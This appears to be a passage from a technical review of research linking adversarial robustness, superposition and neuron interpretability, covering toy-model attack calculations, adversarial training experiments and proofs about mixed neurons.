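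Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the clearer gradients through the geometry of images. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic photographs occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all arrangements. We can split a gradient into a part that lies along this surface, $g_{\text{on}}$, and a part at right angles to it, $g_{\text{off}}$. Small random noise $u$ changes the network's output by about $g\cdot u$. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the share of the average squared change that comes from leaving the surface is

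$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g_{\text{on}}\rVert^2+\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}.$$

This is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface, so the gradient of a network that is relatively insensitive to off-surface noise must lie mostly along the surface, where changes look like changes to a real photograph. If $g_{\text{on}}$ has length 3 and $g_{\text{off}}$ has length 4, the share is 64 per cent. Shrinking $g_{\text{off}}$ to length 1 reduces the share to 10 per cent.

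Training for robustness should shrink the off-surface part first, because the network needs the part along the surface to classify photographs. Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with several training methods, including adversarial training and a gradient penalty. They used an autoencoder to estimate the surface, and measured how closely each network's gradients resembled those of an image generator. As they trained for more robustness, the networks became less sensitive to off-surface noise, while their sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. Beyond some point both sensitivities fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like the generator's at an intermediate level of robustness. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rigorously prove robust training must work this way, and that the generator is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier.

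Adversarial training can reduce both off-surface sensitivity and reliance on non-robust features, but the two are different. Photographs hardly vary in off-surface directions, so those directions cannot help to classify them. Non-robust features do help, so they must vary between photographs. Reducing a neuron's off-surface sensitivity would therefore barely change its responses to photographs, while removing its reliance on a non-robust feature would change them. Either change could make saliency maps clearer.

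### Whether training for clarity makes networks robust

Researchers have also tried to make networks robust by making them easier to interpret. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on small pictures of digits and letters with the same kind of gradient penalty as Etmann and colleagues. The gradients became easier to interpret, and the networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. They still seemed vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients, so an interpretable gradient does not guarantee full robustness. But the attacks that fooled them often made one digit look like another, and people rated these errors as more reasonable.

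*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses saliency maps to imitate adversarial training. This made networks more robust on four image datasets, and more detailed maps helped more. Srinivas and colleagues also cite work by Ganz and colleagues, who raised robustness by training networks to have gradients that make sense to people. All three methods act on gradients, so they provide no evidence that monosemantic neurons make a network robust.

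Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, came closer to testing that claim. They first trained a ResNet-18 without labels, by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of the same photograph and differently to other photographs. They obtained more monosemantic features in two ways. One was to repeat the training with a ReLU on the network's output. The other was to pass the original network's activations through a sparse autoencoder. They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features, with some of the labels replaced by wrong ones. These are the accuracies on a 100-class version of ImageNet:

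| Features | Correct labels | Half the labels wrong | 90 per cent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Trained with a ReLU on the output | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

The more monosemantic features had a large advantage when most labels were wrong, but none when the labels were correct. They also did better when random noise was added to the test photographs. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues adjusted whole networks using a tenth of the labelled photographs. Keeping the features non-negative lowered accuracy on the training photographs but raised it on new ones by up to 3.9 percentage points, a sign of less overfitting.

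These results concern wrong labels, random noise and scarce data rather than attacks, and random noise is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. It is also unclear whether monosemantic neurons caused the gains. Rotating a layer's axes can make monosemantic neurons polysemantic, but a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent would reach the same accuracy because it can rotate its weights to match. The ReLU and the autoencoder must have changed something else, perhaps by making the activations sparse. The autoencoder also leaves the original network and any superposition in it unchanged, so its gains can't show that removing superposition from a network makes it robust.

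### What each explanation predicts for single neurons

Robustness and interpretability tend to go together, whichever of the two a researcher trains for. At least four explanations predict this, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which is correct. They make different predictions about the neurons of a robust network.

| Explanation | Single neurons | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|
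| One property directly causes the other | Equally clear in all equally robust networks | No definite prediction |
| Regularisation causes both | Smoother synthesised images, with similar responses to photographs | No change needed |
| Training removes non-robust features | Visible patterns in place of unnameable ones, with no need for fewer concepts per neuron | Lower, unless other features fill the space |
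| Training reduces superposition | Fewer unrelated concepts per neuron | Lower |

A simple, direct causal link between robustness and interpretability is hard to defend. The networks that Ross and Doshi-Velez trained with a gradient penalty had clear gradients but weak defences against direct attack, and Srinivas and colleagues found that very robust networks had less natural gradients than moderately robust ones. A narrower version of the link could still hold for neurons, since neither study scored their interpretability.

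Regularisation means any pressure in training that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. It would explain why a gradient penalty and adversarial training have similar effects on saliency maps. Regularisation often helps when data is scarce, but too much of it can hurt when data is plentiful, which fits another result from Tsipras and colleagues. They found that adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary images when they had few training images, most clearly for handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full training sets.

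The removal of useful patterns would explain that loss of accuracy too, but the loss isn't decisive evidence that training removes them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that image classifiers can be both accurate and robust, because images from different classes are far enough apart in the standard datasets it examines. The loss may instead occur because current training methods fail to find such a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe a case where ordinary training finds a fragile classifier and adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust.

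The neurons' responses to photographs are better evidence for this explanation. Neurons in robust classifiers shift towards colours and textures, which shows that adversarial training does more than smooth the gradients. But those studies counted neurons that matched a labelled concept, and did not test whether non-robust features had disappeared. Researchers could test this by applying the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues to each neuron, measuring how well its activation predicts a class before and after an attack. If the correlation reverses, and the photographs that activate the neuron most have no theme that anyone can name, the neuron might be detecting a single non-robust feature. That would be evidence against the assumption that monosemantic neurons are easy to interpret.

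*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents superposition as a rival to the explanation given by Ilyas and colleagues. Interference alone does not easily explain the relabelling experiment. Suppose an attack makes a network classify an image as a cat by slightly activating many unrelated features whose directions overlap with the one for cats. A new network trained on such images would learn to associate those unrelated features with cats, which should not help it recognise real cats. Such training might help if the two networks arranged their features in the same way, so that interference in one resembled interference in the other.

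Both accounts could also be true. Suppose a layer with 100 neurons represents 150 features, of which 60 are non-robust. If adversarial training removes those 60, the other 90 can each have their own neuron, and the layer no longer needs superposition. The neurons may then become more monosemantic, and people may also find it easier to recognize what they detect. A fall in features per dimension would fit either account, so researchers have to measure which features disappeared as well as how many. They can do this in toy networks, where they decide which features are robust.

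The filtered photographs of Ilyas and colleagues offer another way to separate the explanations in image classifiers. A network trained on them becomes robust through ordinary training, without attacks or a gradient penalty. Ilyas and colleagues reported the network's accuracy but not what its neurons respond to. If its neurons were as easy to interpret as those of an adversarially trained network, removing non-robust patterns from the data would be enough to explain the improvement. Measuring superposition in the same network would then show whether removing those patterns had also reduced it.

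## Attacks on toy networks that compress their features

If adversarial training makes neurons more interpretable by reducing superposition, then superposition must make networks easier to attack. Otherwise, training against attacks would not push a network to reduce it. Toy networks allow a cleaner test of this than image classifiers because the researcher chooses the features.

### How an attacker uses interference

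Suppose a feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 or −0.1 with the directions of 20 other features. An attacker changes each of those 20 features by 0.1, choosing the signs so that every change pushes the first feature's reading the same way. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the reading moves by 0.2. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the reading would typically move by about 0.01 × √20 ≈ 0.045.

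A network can filter out random interference, but not the interference an attacker creates deliberately. A bias of −0.1 turns a false reading of 0.045 into zero but only reduces a false reading of 0.2 to 0.1. Training sets the bias to suit the interference that normally occurs, so the network can work well on ordinary data and still fail under attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* adds that the errors can build up through a deep network, because false activations in one layer are inputs to the next.

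How much interference helps the attacker depends on what the budget limits. If each feature may change by up to 0.1, changing the target feature moves its reading by 0.1, and changing the other 20 adds 0.2 through interference, which triples the effect. Interference helps much less if the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing the other 20 features by 0.1 each uses a length of 0.45 and moves the target's reading by 0.2, whereas a change of the same length to the target feature alone would move it by 0.45. The best attack spreads the budget over all 21 features in proportion to their dot products with the target. It moves the reading by √1.2, or about 1.1, times the budget, which is only 10 per cent more than changing the target feature alone.

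### Vulnerability and features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues tested this in their basic toy network, whose output depends on the matrix $W^TW$. Without superposition, its row for the first feature is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$. With superposition, the row is more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \ldots)$, and every small entry gives an attacker another way to disturb the feature. More training data may not help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

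*Toy Models of Superposition* allowed the attacker to change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Its first attacks used gradient descent, which worked badly when features were extremely sparse because the output ReLUs were at zero 99 per cent of the time and the gradient gave the attack no direction. The paper therefore calculated the best attack on each feature, which changes the input along that feature's row of $W^TW$, and used whichever attack did the most damage.

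As features became sparser, the network became more than three times as vulnerable as one without superposition. The increase closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* repeats the experiment with a different attack and also finds that vulnerability generally rises with superposition.

We can expect a network to be more vulnerable to attack when it packs more features into each dimension. If we ignore the ReLU and the bias, the best attack on a feature's reading changes it by the budget times the length of the feature's row. When features of length 1 are spread evenly over the dimensions, the squared length of each row equals the number of features per dimension. For example, three features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions give the row (1, −0.5, −0.5), whose squared length is 1.5. The squared error in that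 reading therefore grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension. The attack also changes the other readings, so this doesn't give the network's total error.

Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are compelling explanations that don't involve it. But they pointed out that superposition would explain several known facts. It would explain why robust networks are less accurate, since they would have had to give up some features. It would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, if correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their features in similar ways.

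### Whether the trend shows a cause

In the experiment, superposition and vulnerability rise together, but the number of features might cause the vulnerability instead. A network with sparser features also represents more of them, and an attacker with more features to manipulate may do more damage however the network arranges them. The hidden layer stays the same size, so the number of features and the number per dimension rise together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

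Another objection is that features per dimension depends on the scale of the weights, which is largely arbitrary in many networks. Doubling the weights of one layer in a ReLU classifier without biases doubles all its output scores, so the same class still scores highest, but the measure quadruples. This is a good reason not to apply the measure to image classifiers, but it doesn't undermine the toy experiment. There, the same matrix $W$ writes the features in and reads them out, so doubling it would make a feature of strength 1 read as 4. The loss penalises that heavily, which keeps the length of each represented feature close to 1.

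The starting weights might also matter. Standard software scales them by layer width, and Elhage and colleagues don't appear to report how they set theirs. This seems a minor problem, because the comparison is between levels of sparsity rather than widths, and the loss largely determines the length of the feature directions by the end of training.

The strongest objection comes from real networks. Huang and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition makes networks vulnerable, the deep, narrow networks should have been less robust.

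But it isn't clear that the superposition account predicts this. Two networks that learn the same features and have the same number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition overall, whatever their shape. However, each layer has to carry the information that later layers need, and a narrow layer has fewer neurons to carry it, though depth changes how a network computes and may let each layer hold fewer features at a time. Without a measurement of superposition in both kinds of network, the result is evidence against a simple link between narrow layers and vulnerability, but only weak evidence against the interference mechanism.

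### A task where the right answer is always known

Toy networks that reconstruct their input are awkward to test with attacks, because if an attacker raises a feature, the network is correct to output a higher value. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by using a classification task whose correct answer they could recalculate after any change to the input.

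Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, divided into $k$ groups. The correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions and then calculates a score for each class:

$$h=W_ex,\qquad z=W_dh.$$

Because the network had fewer dimensions than classes, it had to give some classes overlapping directions, but it was still more than 95 per cent accurate. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

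The best attack follows from a short calculation. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the rows of $W_d$ that produce the scores for the correct class $a$ and the attacker's class $b$. A change $\delta$ in the input moves the hidden activation by $W_e\delta$, so the difference between the two scores changes by

$$(w_b-w_a)^TW_e\,\delta=\delta\cdot\big[W_e^T(w_b-w_a)\big].$$

For a change $\delta$ of fixed length, this dot product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the bracket, so the best attack is proportional to $W_e^T(w_b-w_a)$. In the trained networks, the direction $v_i$ that encoded the numbers in group $i$ nearly matched the direction $w_i$ used to compute that class's score. The attack therefore changes each number in group $i$ by an amount proportional to $v_i\cdot(v_b-v_a)$. Changing groups other than $a$ and $b$ also helps the attack if their directions overlap with $v_b-v_a$.

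One arrangement that Stevinson and colleagues discuss places three classes in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). Suppose each group contains one number and the input is (0.35, 0.6, 0), so class 2 is correct. The best attack to make the network answer class 1 instead is proportional to (1, −1, 1.41). The table shows its effect with a budget of 0.2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
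|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Original score | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Altered input | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Altered score | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Group 2 still has the largest number, but class 1 now has the highest score. The largest change was to group 3, which raised the score for class 1 and lowered the score for class 2. If each class had its own dimension, changing group 3 would not help the attacker. The best attack would change the input to about (0.49, 0.46, 0), and the network would correctly answer 1 because group 1 would then have the largest number.

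### How closely real attacks follow the prediction

Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks this formula predicts with those found by projected gradient descent. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored zero. Adding a ReLU and biases to the output hardly changed the results for the two larger networks.

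This agreement would also occur without superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and projected gradient descent follows gradients. An attack that uses no gradients is a better test. One based on random search had a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network, which is well above chance, though any successful attack on a linear network has to move partly along the gradient. The attacks also changed unrelated groups, and that result does depend on superposition. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

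They then removed superposition by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. It learned to put the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. The task makes this result easier to get, because each score can match its group's sum, so any change that alters the network's answer also alters the correct one. The data also contain no useful non-robust features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, so without superposition the attacker has little left to exploit.

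The same experiments help answer the objection that having more features might itself make a network vulnerable. The table gives each network's number of classes and its accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
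| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

In both columns, accuracy falls as more classes share each dimension. Adding classes also makes the task harder, since the two largest sums are then likely to be closer together. But this can't explain the whole pattern. The network with six classes in two dimensions was right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for five classes in five dimensions. Even the network with 20 classes in five dimensions did better than the one with eight classes in two. In these networks, then, crowding made attacks easier. (The top row is below 100 per cent probably because the measure also counts ordinary mistakes and attacks that changed the correct answer.)

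### Why an attack on one network fools another

If an attack depends on how a network arranges its features, it should work on another network with the same arrangement. Only the dot products between directions matter, so rotating all the directions together leaves $W_e^T(w_b-w_a)$ unchanged, for the same reason that rotating $W$ leaves the basic toy network's output unchanged.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. They trained networks from different random starting weights and tested attacks made for one network on another. The middle column gives the correlation between two networks' dot products (after scaling every direction to the same length), for six classes in two dimensions. The last column gives the share of attacks that worked on the other network.

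| Inputs | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Groups in a ring, with neighbours often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

Correlated inputs limit the possible arrangements because overlap does the most harm between groups that are often active together. When inputs came in pairs, the network put the members of each pair at right angles, but the rest of the arrangement could vary in many ways. Elhage and colleagues had found the same right angles in their own networks. With the ring, the order of the classes was nearly the same every time.

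Interference could explain the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues only if separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways. These results show that correlated data can make them do so. But Stevinson and colleagues only tested whether attacks transfer, and did not test whether a new network can learn from them.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to the feature itself. In Stevinson and colleagues' explanation, however, the same feature might be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the answer.

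### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

To see whether the mechanism appears in larger networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. These networks divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Each had a layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the output. The researchers used each class's output weights as its direction, so they could measure the overlap between classes directly.

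For each successful attack, they compared the estimated effect of the altered pixels on each class's score with the change predicted from the overlap between class directions. They left out the original class and the target class, whose scores have to change anyway. One attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy under attack |
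|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 0.43 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8% |

The attacks behind these figures could change each colour value by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The overlap predicted their side effects well when the layer was narrow, but poorly when each class could have its own dimension. The sharp drop in ordinary accuracy in the narrowest layers doesn't seem to explain this trend, because ResNet-50 showed the same trend while its accuracy fell only from 97.2 to 94.5 per cent.

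The output layer is linear, so anything that moves the activation from the truck direction towards the car direction will disturb the other classes in this same pattern, whatever made the activation easy to move. Predicting these side effects therefore doesn't explain why an attack succeeds.

The last column is a better guide to the cause, and it doesn't support overlap between classes as the explanation. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the overlap by about four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of the images each network normally got right, it fell from 20 to 15 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues argue that low capacity doesn't fully explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur, rose from 50 to 77 per cent as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack stayed low. That is a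 fair argument, but the same figures also show that a classifier can be almost as easy to fool when its classes barely overlap.

These attacks reduced every network's accuracy to nearly the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so a weaker attack might have revealed a difference. The experiment also changed superposition only among the ten classes, in one layer. Earlier layers probably contain many more features, and an attack could exploit interference there. Stevinson and colleagues would need to find those features to test this.

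A bottleneck like the one they built can also form during training. They trained vision transformers with increasing weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks the weights. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance in the representation fell from 29 to 6, although the layer still had 384. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create adversarial weaknesses. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, because it was also high in networks that were no easier to fool than the others.

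Separately trained classifiers also arranged their classes in similar ways, such as placing cats close to dogs, which fits the explanation of transfer. The similarity depended on the classes being hard to tell apart. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied at random between training runs.

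### Vulnerable without superposition, and robust with it

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to attack, but that a network can also be vulnerable without it. For example, the single neuron that averaged the weakly predictive numbers of Tsipras and colleagues had no overlapping features but was easy to fool.

Robustness isn't a reliable sign of low superposition either. Superposition made the toy networks easier to attack, but the size of the effect depended on other factors. The network with 20 classes in five dimensions was right 33.5 per cent of the time under attack, compared with 31 per cent for the network with six classes in two dimensions, even though it had four classes per dimension rather than three.

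A network's vulnerability to attack depends on how its features are arranged as well as how many there are. In the example with three classes, moving the third direction from (0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0.71) would leave the number of features per dimension unchanged. But group 3 would affect the scores for classes 1 and 2 equally, so an attacker could no longer use it to turn one into the other. Classes 2 and 3 would become easier to confuse, because their directions would be only 45 degrees apart. Adversarial training could make a network more robust by moving the overlaps between features to where they do less harm, or by removing a weakness unrelated to superposition.

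These attacks exploit interference between features, regardless of how many features each neuron responds to. This kind of attack wouldn't work on layer (b) of the first table because its features don't interfere, even though both neurons are polysemantic. Rotating that layer could make its neurons monosemantic without making the network any harder to attack.

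## Adversarial training in toy networks

If superposition makes toy networks easier to attack, training them on attacked inputs should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues briefly tried this on their basic network. To keep training fast, they attacked one randomly chosen feature at a time, using the best attack on that feature, which they could calculate directly. Superposition fell, but to eliminate it they had to let the attacker change an input by 80 per cent of its length, compared with 10 per cent when measuring vulnerability. A change that large can shrink an input to a fifth of its strength. They found this result unsatisfying and thought stronger attacks might work better, but adversarial training was demanding and complicated, so they turned to other ways of reducing superposition.

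### Fewer features per dimension

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis adversarially trained toy networks with an attack budget of 10 per cent. The networks had 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units, with no nonlinearity in the hidden layer. Half of the training loss came from ordinary inputs and half from attacked ones. Each attack added a little noise to the input and then took one step in the direction that raised the loss fastest. Training lasted 150,000 steps. The chance that a feature was present ranged from 10 to 100 per cent.

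At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones and were less vulnerable to attack. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier comparison between levels of sparsity, because the training changed while the data stayed the same. However, the networks may also have differed in how long they were trained, since Gorton and Lewis followed the common practice of training for longer under attack and don't appear to say how long they trained the ordinary networks.

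They also compared the overlaps between features in one ordinary and one robust network and found about twice as much interference in the ordinary one. This adds little to the first result. If features of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, with $r$ features per dimension, the squared overlaps between different features add up to $20r(r-1)$. That is 40 when $r$ is 2 and about 19 when $r$ is 1.6, so a modest fall in the number of features is enough to halve the interference.

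Gorton and Lewis explain the fall by arguing that ordinary training reduces the interference that occurs on typical inputs, while adversarial training reduces the maximum interference an attacker can cause. In the earlier example of a feature that overlaps with 20 others, the bias removed random interference but not all of an attacker's, so only adversarial training pushes the network to drop some of the 20. If it drops ten, the attacker can move the reading only half as far, and the bias removes the attacker's remaining interference too. Gorton and Lewis offer this explanation as an intuition and don't derive it.

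But the number of features can't be the whole explanation, because robust networks were often harder to attack than their features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others, but when they drew the overlaps as graphs, those for robust and ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity looked very similar. Adversarial training may also have made the biases more negative, which would block small attacks without changing the feature directions or the measured features per dimension.

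Vulnerability dips where networks store their features in opposed pairs, which is the clearest sign that arrangement matters. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but the output ReLU may cause it. Only one of the two readings in an opposed pair can be positive at a time, so an attack on the pair can change only one output. If three features are spaced evenly around a circle and two are present at full strength, an attack can change two outputs. An attack of length $\epsilon$ can then change the outputs by $1.5\epsilon$, compared with $1.41\epsilon$ for the opposed pair, even though the pair has more features per dimension (2 instead of 1.5). The three-feature arrangement is safer when only one feature is present, so this could explain the dip only if several features are often present together.

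### Which features a robust network drops

Features per dimension could fall because a network represents fewer features or because it makes all its feature directions a little shorter. To distinguish the two, Elimadi, an independent researcher, counted dropped features in the preprint *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026). Elimadi used the same kind of network and training, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. At each of four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one.

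Elimadi then made some features more fragile than others, multiplying the values of a random 30 of the 100 features by 6 and those of the other 70, the weak features, by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels. The ordinary network dropped none when features were present 10 or 12 per cent of the time. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes networks drop non-robust features, the fragile but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described.

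But the choice of data partly produces this outcome. In Elimadi's code, a feature that is present has a value between the sparsity level and 1 before scaling, so the weak features never exceed 0.2 and the strong ones are always above 4.6. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input's length, or between 0.9 and 1.4. An attacker can therefore erase a weak feature, or fake one at more than four times its maximum natural value, but cannot erase a strong one.

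The weak features also have little effect on the network's loss. Squared error counts a missing strong feature 900 times as heavily as a missing weak one, since $(6/0.2)^2=900$. When features are present 10 per cent of the time, dropping all 70 weak ones adds only about 0.25 to the squared error of an average input. By contrast, the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs were very useful. Elimadi could separate the effects of fragility and low value by giving errors on the weak features 900 times the weight in the loss. But the ordinary network kept the weak features at two of the four levels, so their low value alone doesn't explain why the robust network dropped them.

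The conclusion fits poorly with Elimadi's first experiment, in which all 100 features had the same strength, frequency and importance, so none was more fragile than another before training began. Adversarial training still made the network drop more of them. It can therefore reduce superposition even when no feature is naturally more fragile than the others, though naturally fragile features may be dropped first.

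The range of sparsity is narrow too. Elimadi chose levels between 0.78 and 0.90 because the robust network consistently dropped more features there. Both kinds of network dropped most of their features at 0.7 and below, and represented all of them at 0.98 and above. The result at high sparsity matters more, because researchers believe that most features in real networks are rare, and Gorton and Lewis didn't test any that were present less than 10 per cent of the time. The way the attack budget was set may partly explain that result. The budget is 10 per cent of the input's length, and rare features make inputs shorter, so the attack becomes weaker relative to a single feature. With Elimadi's equal features, the budget is about 0.4 at a sparsity of 0.78 and 0.13 at 0.98, while a feature that is present has a value near 1 in both cases.

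Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the network kept, but this evidence is hard to use. The paper's formula, $WW^T$, compares the 20 hidden units with each other, but comparing the 100 features requires $W^TW$. This is probably a misprint, since the analysis needs 100 values and $WW^T$ has only 20 rows. The evidence would still be hard to use with the right matrix, because Elimadi seems to scale every direction to the same length first. For a dropped feature, that magnifies any tiny weights that remain after training.

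For the features that the network kept, the overlaps with all the others added up to nearly −1, which Elimadi takes as a sign of opposed pairs. But any set of directions of length 1 that add up to zero gives −1, including both an opposed pair and three features spaced evenly around a circle (−0.5 − 0.5 = −1). This total therefore isn't enough to determine which arrangement the network learned.

### What this means for the neurons

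Even if we accept both sets of results, they don't show that adversarial training produces monosemantic neurons. A network that keeps 30 features in 20 dimensions has much less superposition than one that keeps 100, but it still has 1.5 features per dimension. With more features than units, some units must respond to more than one feature.

The hidden layer is also linear, so by the rotation argument, training doesn't favor aligning features with single units. Adversarial training doesn't change this, because the attacks and the loss depend on $W$ only through $W^TW$. Even if adversarial training had left the network with 20 features at right angles, each of the 20 units could still respond to all 20 features.

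Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer would encourage features to align with neurons, but 1.5 features per neuron might still be too many for the neurons to be monosemantic. In the hidden-ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues, at most two of the five neurons were monosemantic at 1.4 features per neuron, and none were at 1.6. Large reductions in superposition may therefore do little to make neurons interpretable until almost no superposition is left.

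Gorton and Lewis list the interpretability of robust networks among the facts that superposition can explain, since neurons can be monosemantic when a network has no superposition. They didn't measure whether any neurons were monosemantic. Elimadi didn't either, and leaves open whether less superposition makes real networks easier to interpret.

### When neurons have a threshold

In a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, mixed neurons can cause fragility even without superposition. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied a network with one hidden ReLU layer that sorts inputs into two classes. The inputs form $k$ clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other, and each class contains several clusters. A network with one neuron per cluster would be robust, but they proved that ordinary gradient descent instead gives each neuron an average of the clusters in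 a class. Fooling this network takes an attack about $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller than fooling the robust one, or about four times smaller with 16 clusters. When they trained the network to identify each input's cluster instead of its class, it learned the clusters separately and became robust without adversarial training.

Adversarial training might also separate mixed neurons for a reason unrelated to superposition. Suppose a network has to output $x_1+x_2$, and its neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold. It could use one neuron for each feature, or two neurons that each compute half of the sum. Both versions are correct when only one feature is present. Now let $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and suppose an attacker can move the input by an L2 distance of up to 0.2. If the separate neurons have a threshold of 0.3, the attacker can't activate the neuron for $x_2$, so the output changes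 by at most 0.2. The mixed neurons are already active, so the attacker can add 0.14 to each feature and change the output by 0.28. If each neuron mixed 16 features, the change would be 0.8.

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, turned this idea into a theorem. Many networks, including some with mixed neurons, come close to the lowest possible loss on ordinary inputs. But if a network also comes close to the lowest loss under attack, almost every one of its neurons responds to a single feature. The theorem covers only networks with far more neurons than features, in which each neuron responds to a limited number of features at similar strengths. It describes the best networks, which training may not find. They also ran a simulation with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, which shows that mixing can make a network easier to attack.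 Because they set the number of features per neuron by hand, the simulation doesn't show whether training would remove the mixing.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analysed the training itself. Their inputs combine $d$ features at right angles, about $k$ of them at a time, and the network has somewhat more than $d$ hidden ReLU neurons. They proved that after ordinary training, many neurons have weights that look like this, up to constant factors:

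$$w\;\approx\;M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}\pm M_{j'}.$$

Here $M_j$ is the direction of the neuron's main feature, and the sum is a weak mixture of all the others. The mixture builds up because every step of gradient descent moves the weights slightly towards whatever correlates with the label. It appears even though the features don't overlap and the layer has more neurons than it needs.

With 10,000 features, 27 of them present at a time, each feature in the mixture has a weight of about 0.003. An ordinary input of length 1 changes the neuron's input through the mixture by about 0.003, because the few features present mostly cancel. An attack of length 0.1 that shifts all 10,000 features in the right directions changes the input to this neuron, and to the others, by about 0.03. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training makes such a network robust while barely changing its weights.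 They infer that training removes the mixture's effect on the output, though they can't say exactly what each neuron's weights look like afterwards.

This is a real change in the neurons, but a person might not notice it. Each neuron has a threshold of roughly 0.19 in this example, so a weak feature presented alone would not activate it. The test that Jermyn and colleagues used presents one feature at a time, so it would score the neuron as monosemantic both before and after adversarial training. But the neuron's synthesised image would probably become clearer, because it includes the whole mixture, like the stripes and specks in the earlier example.

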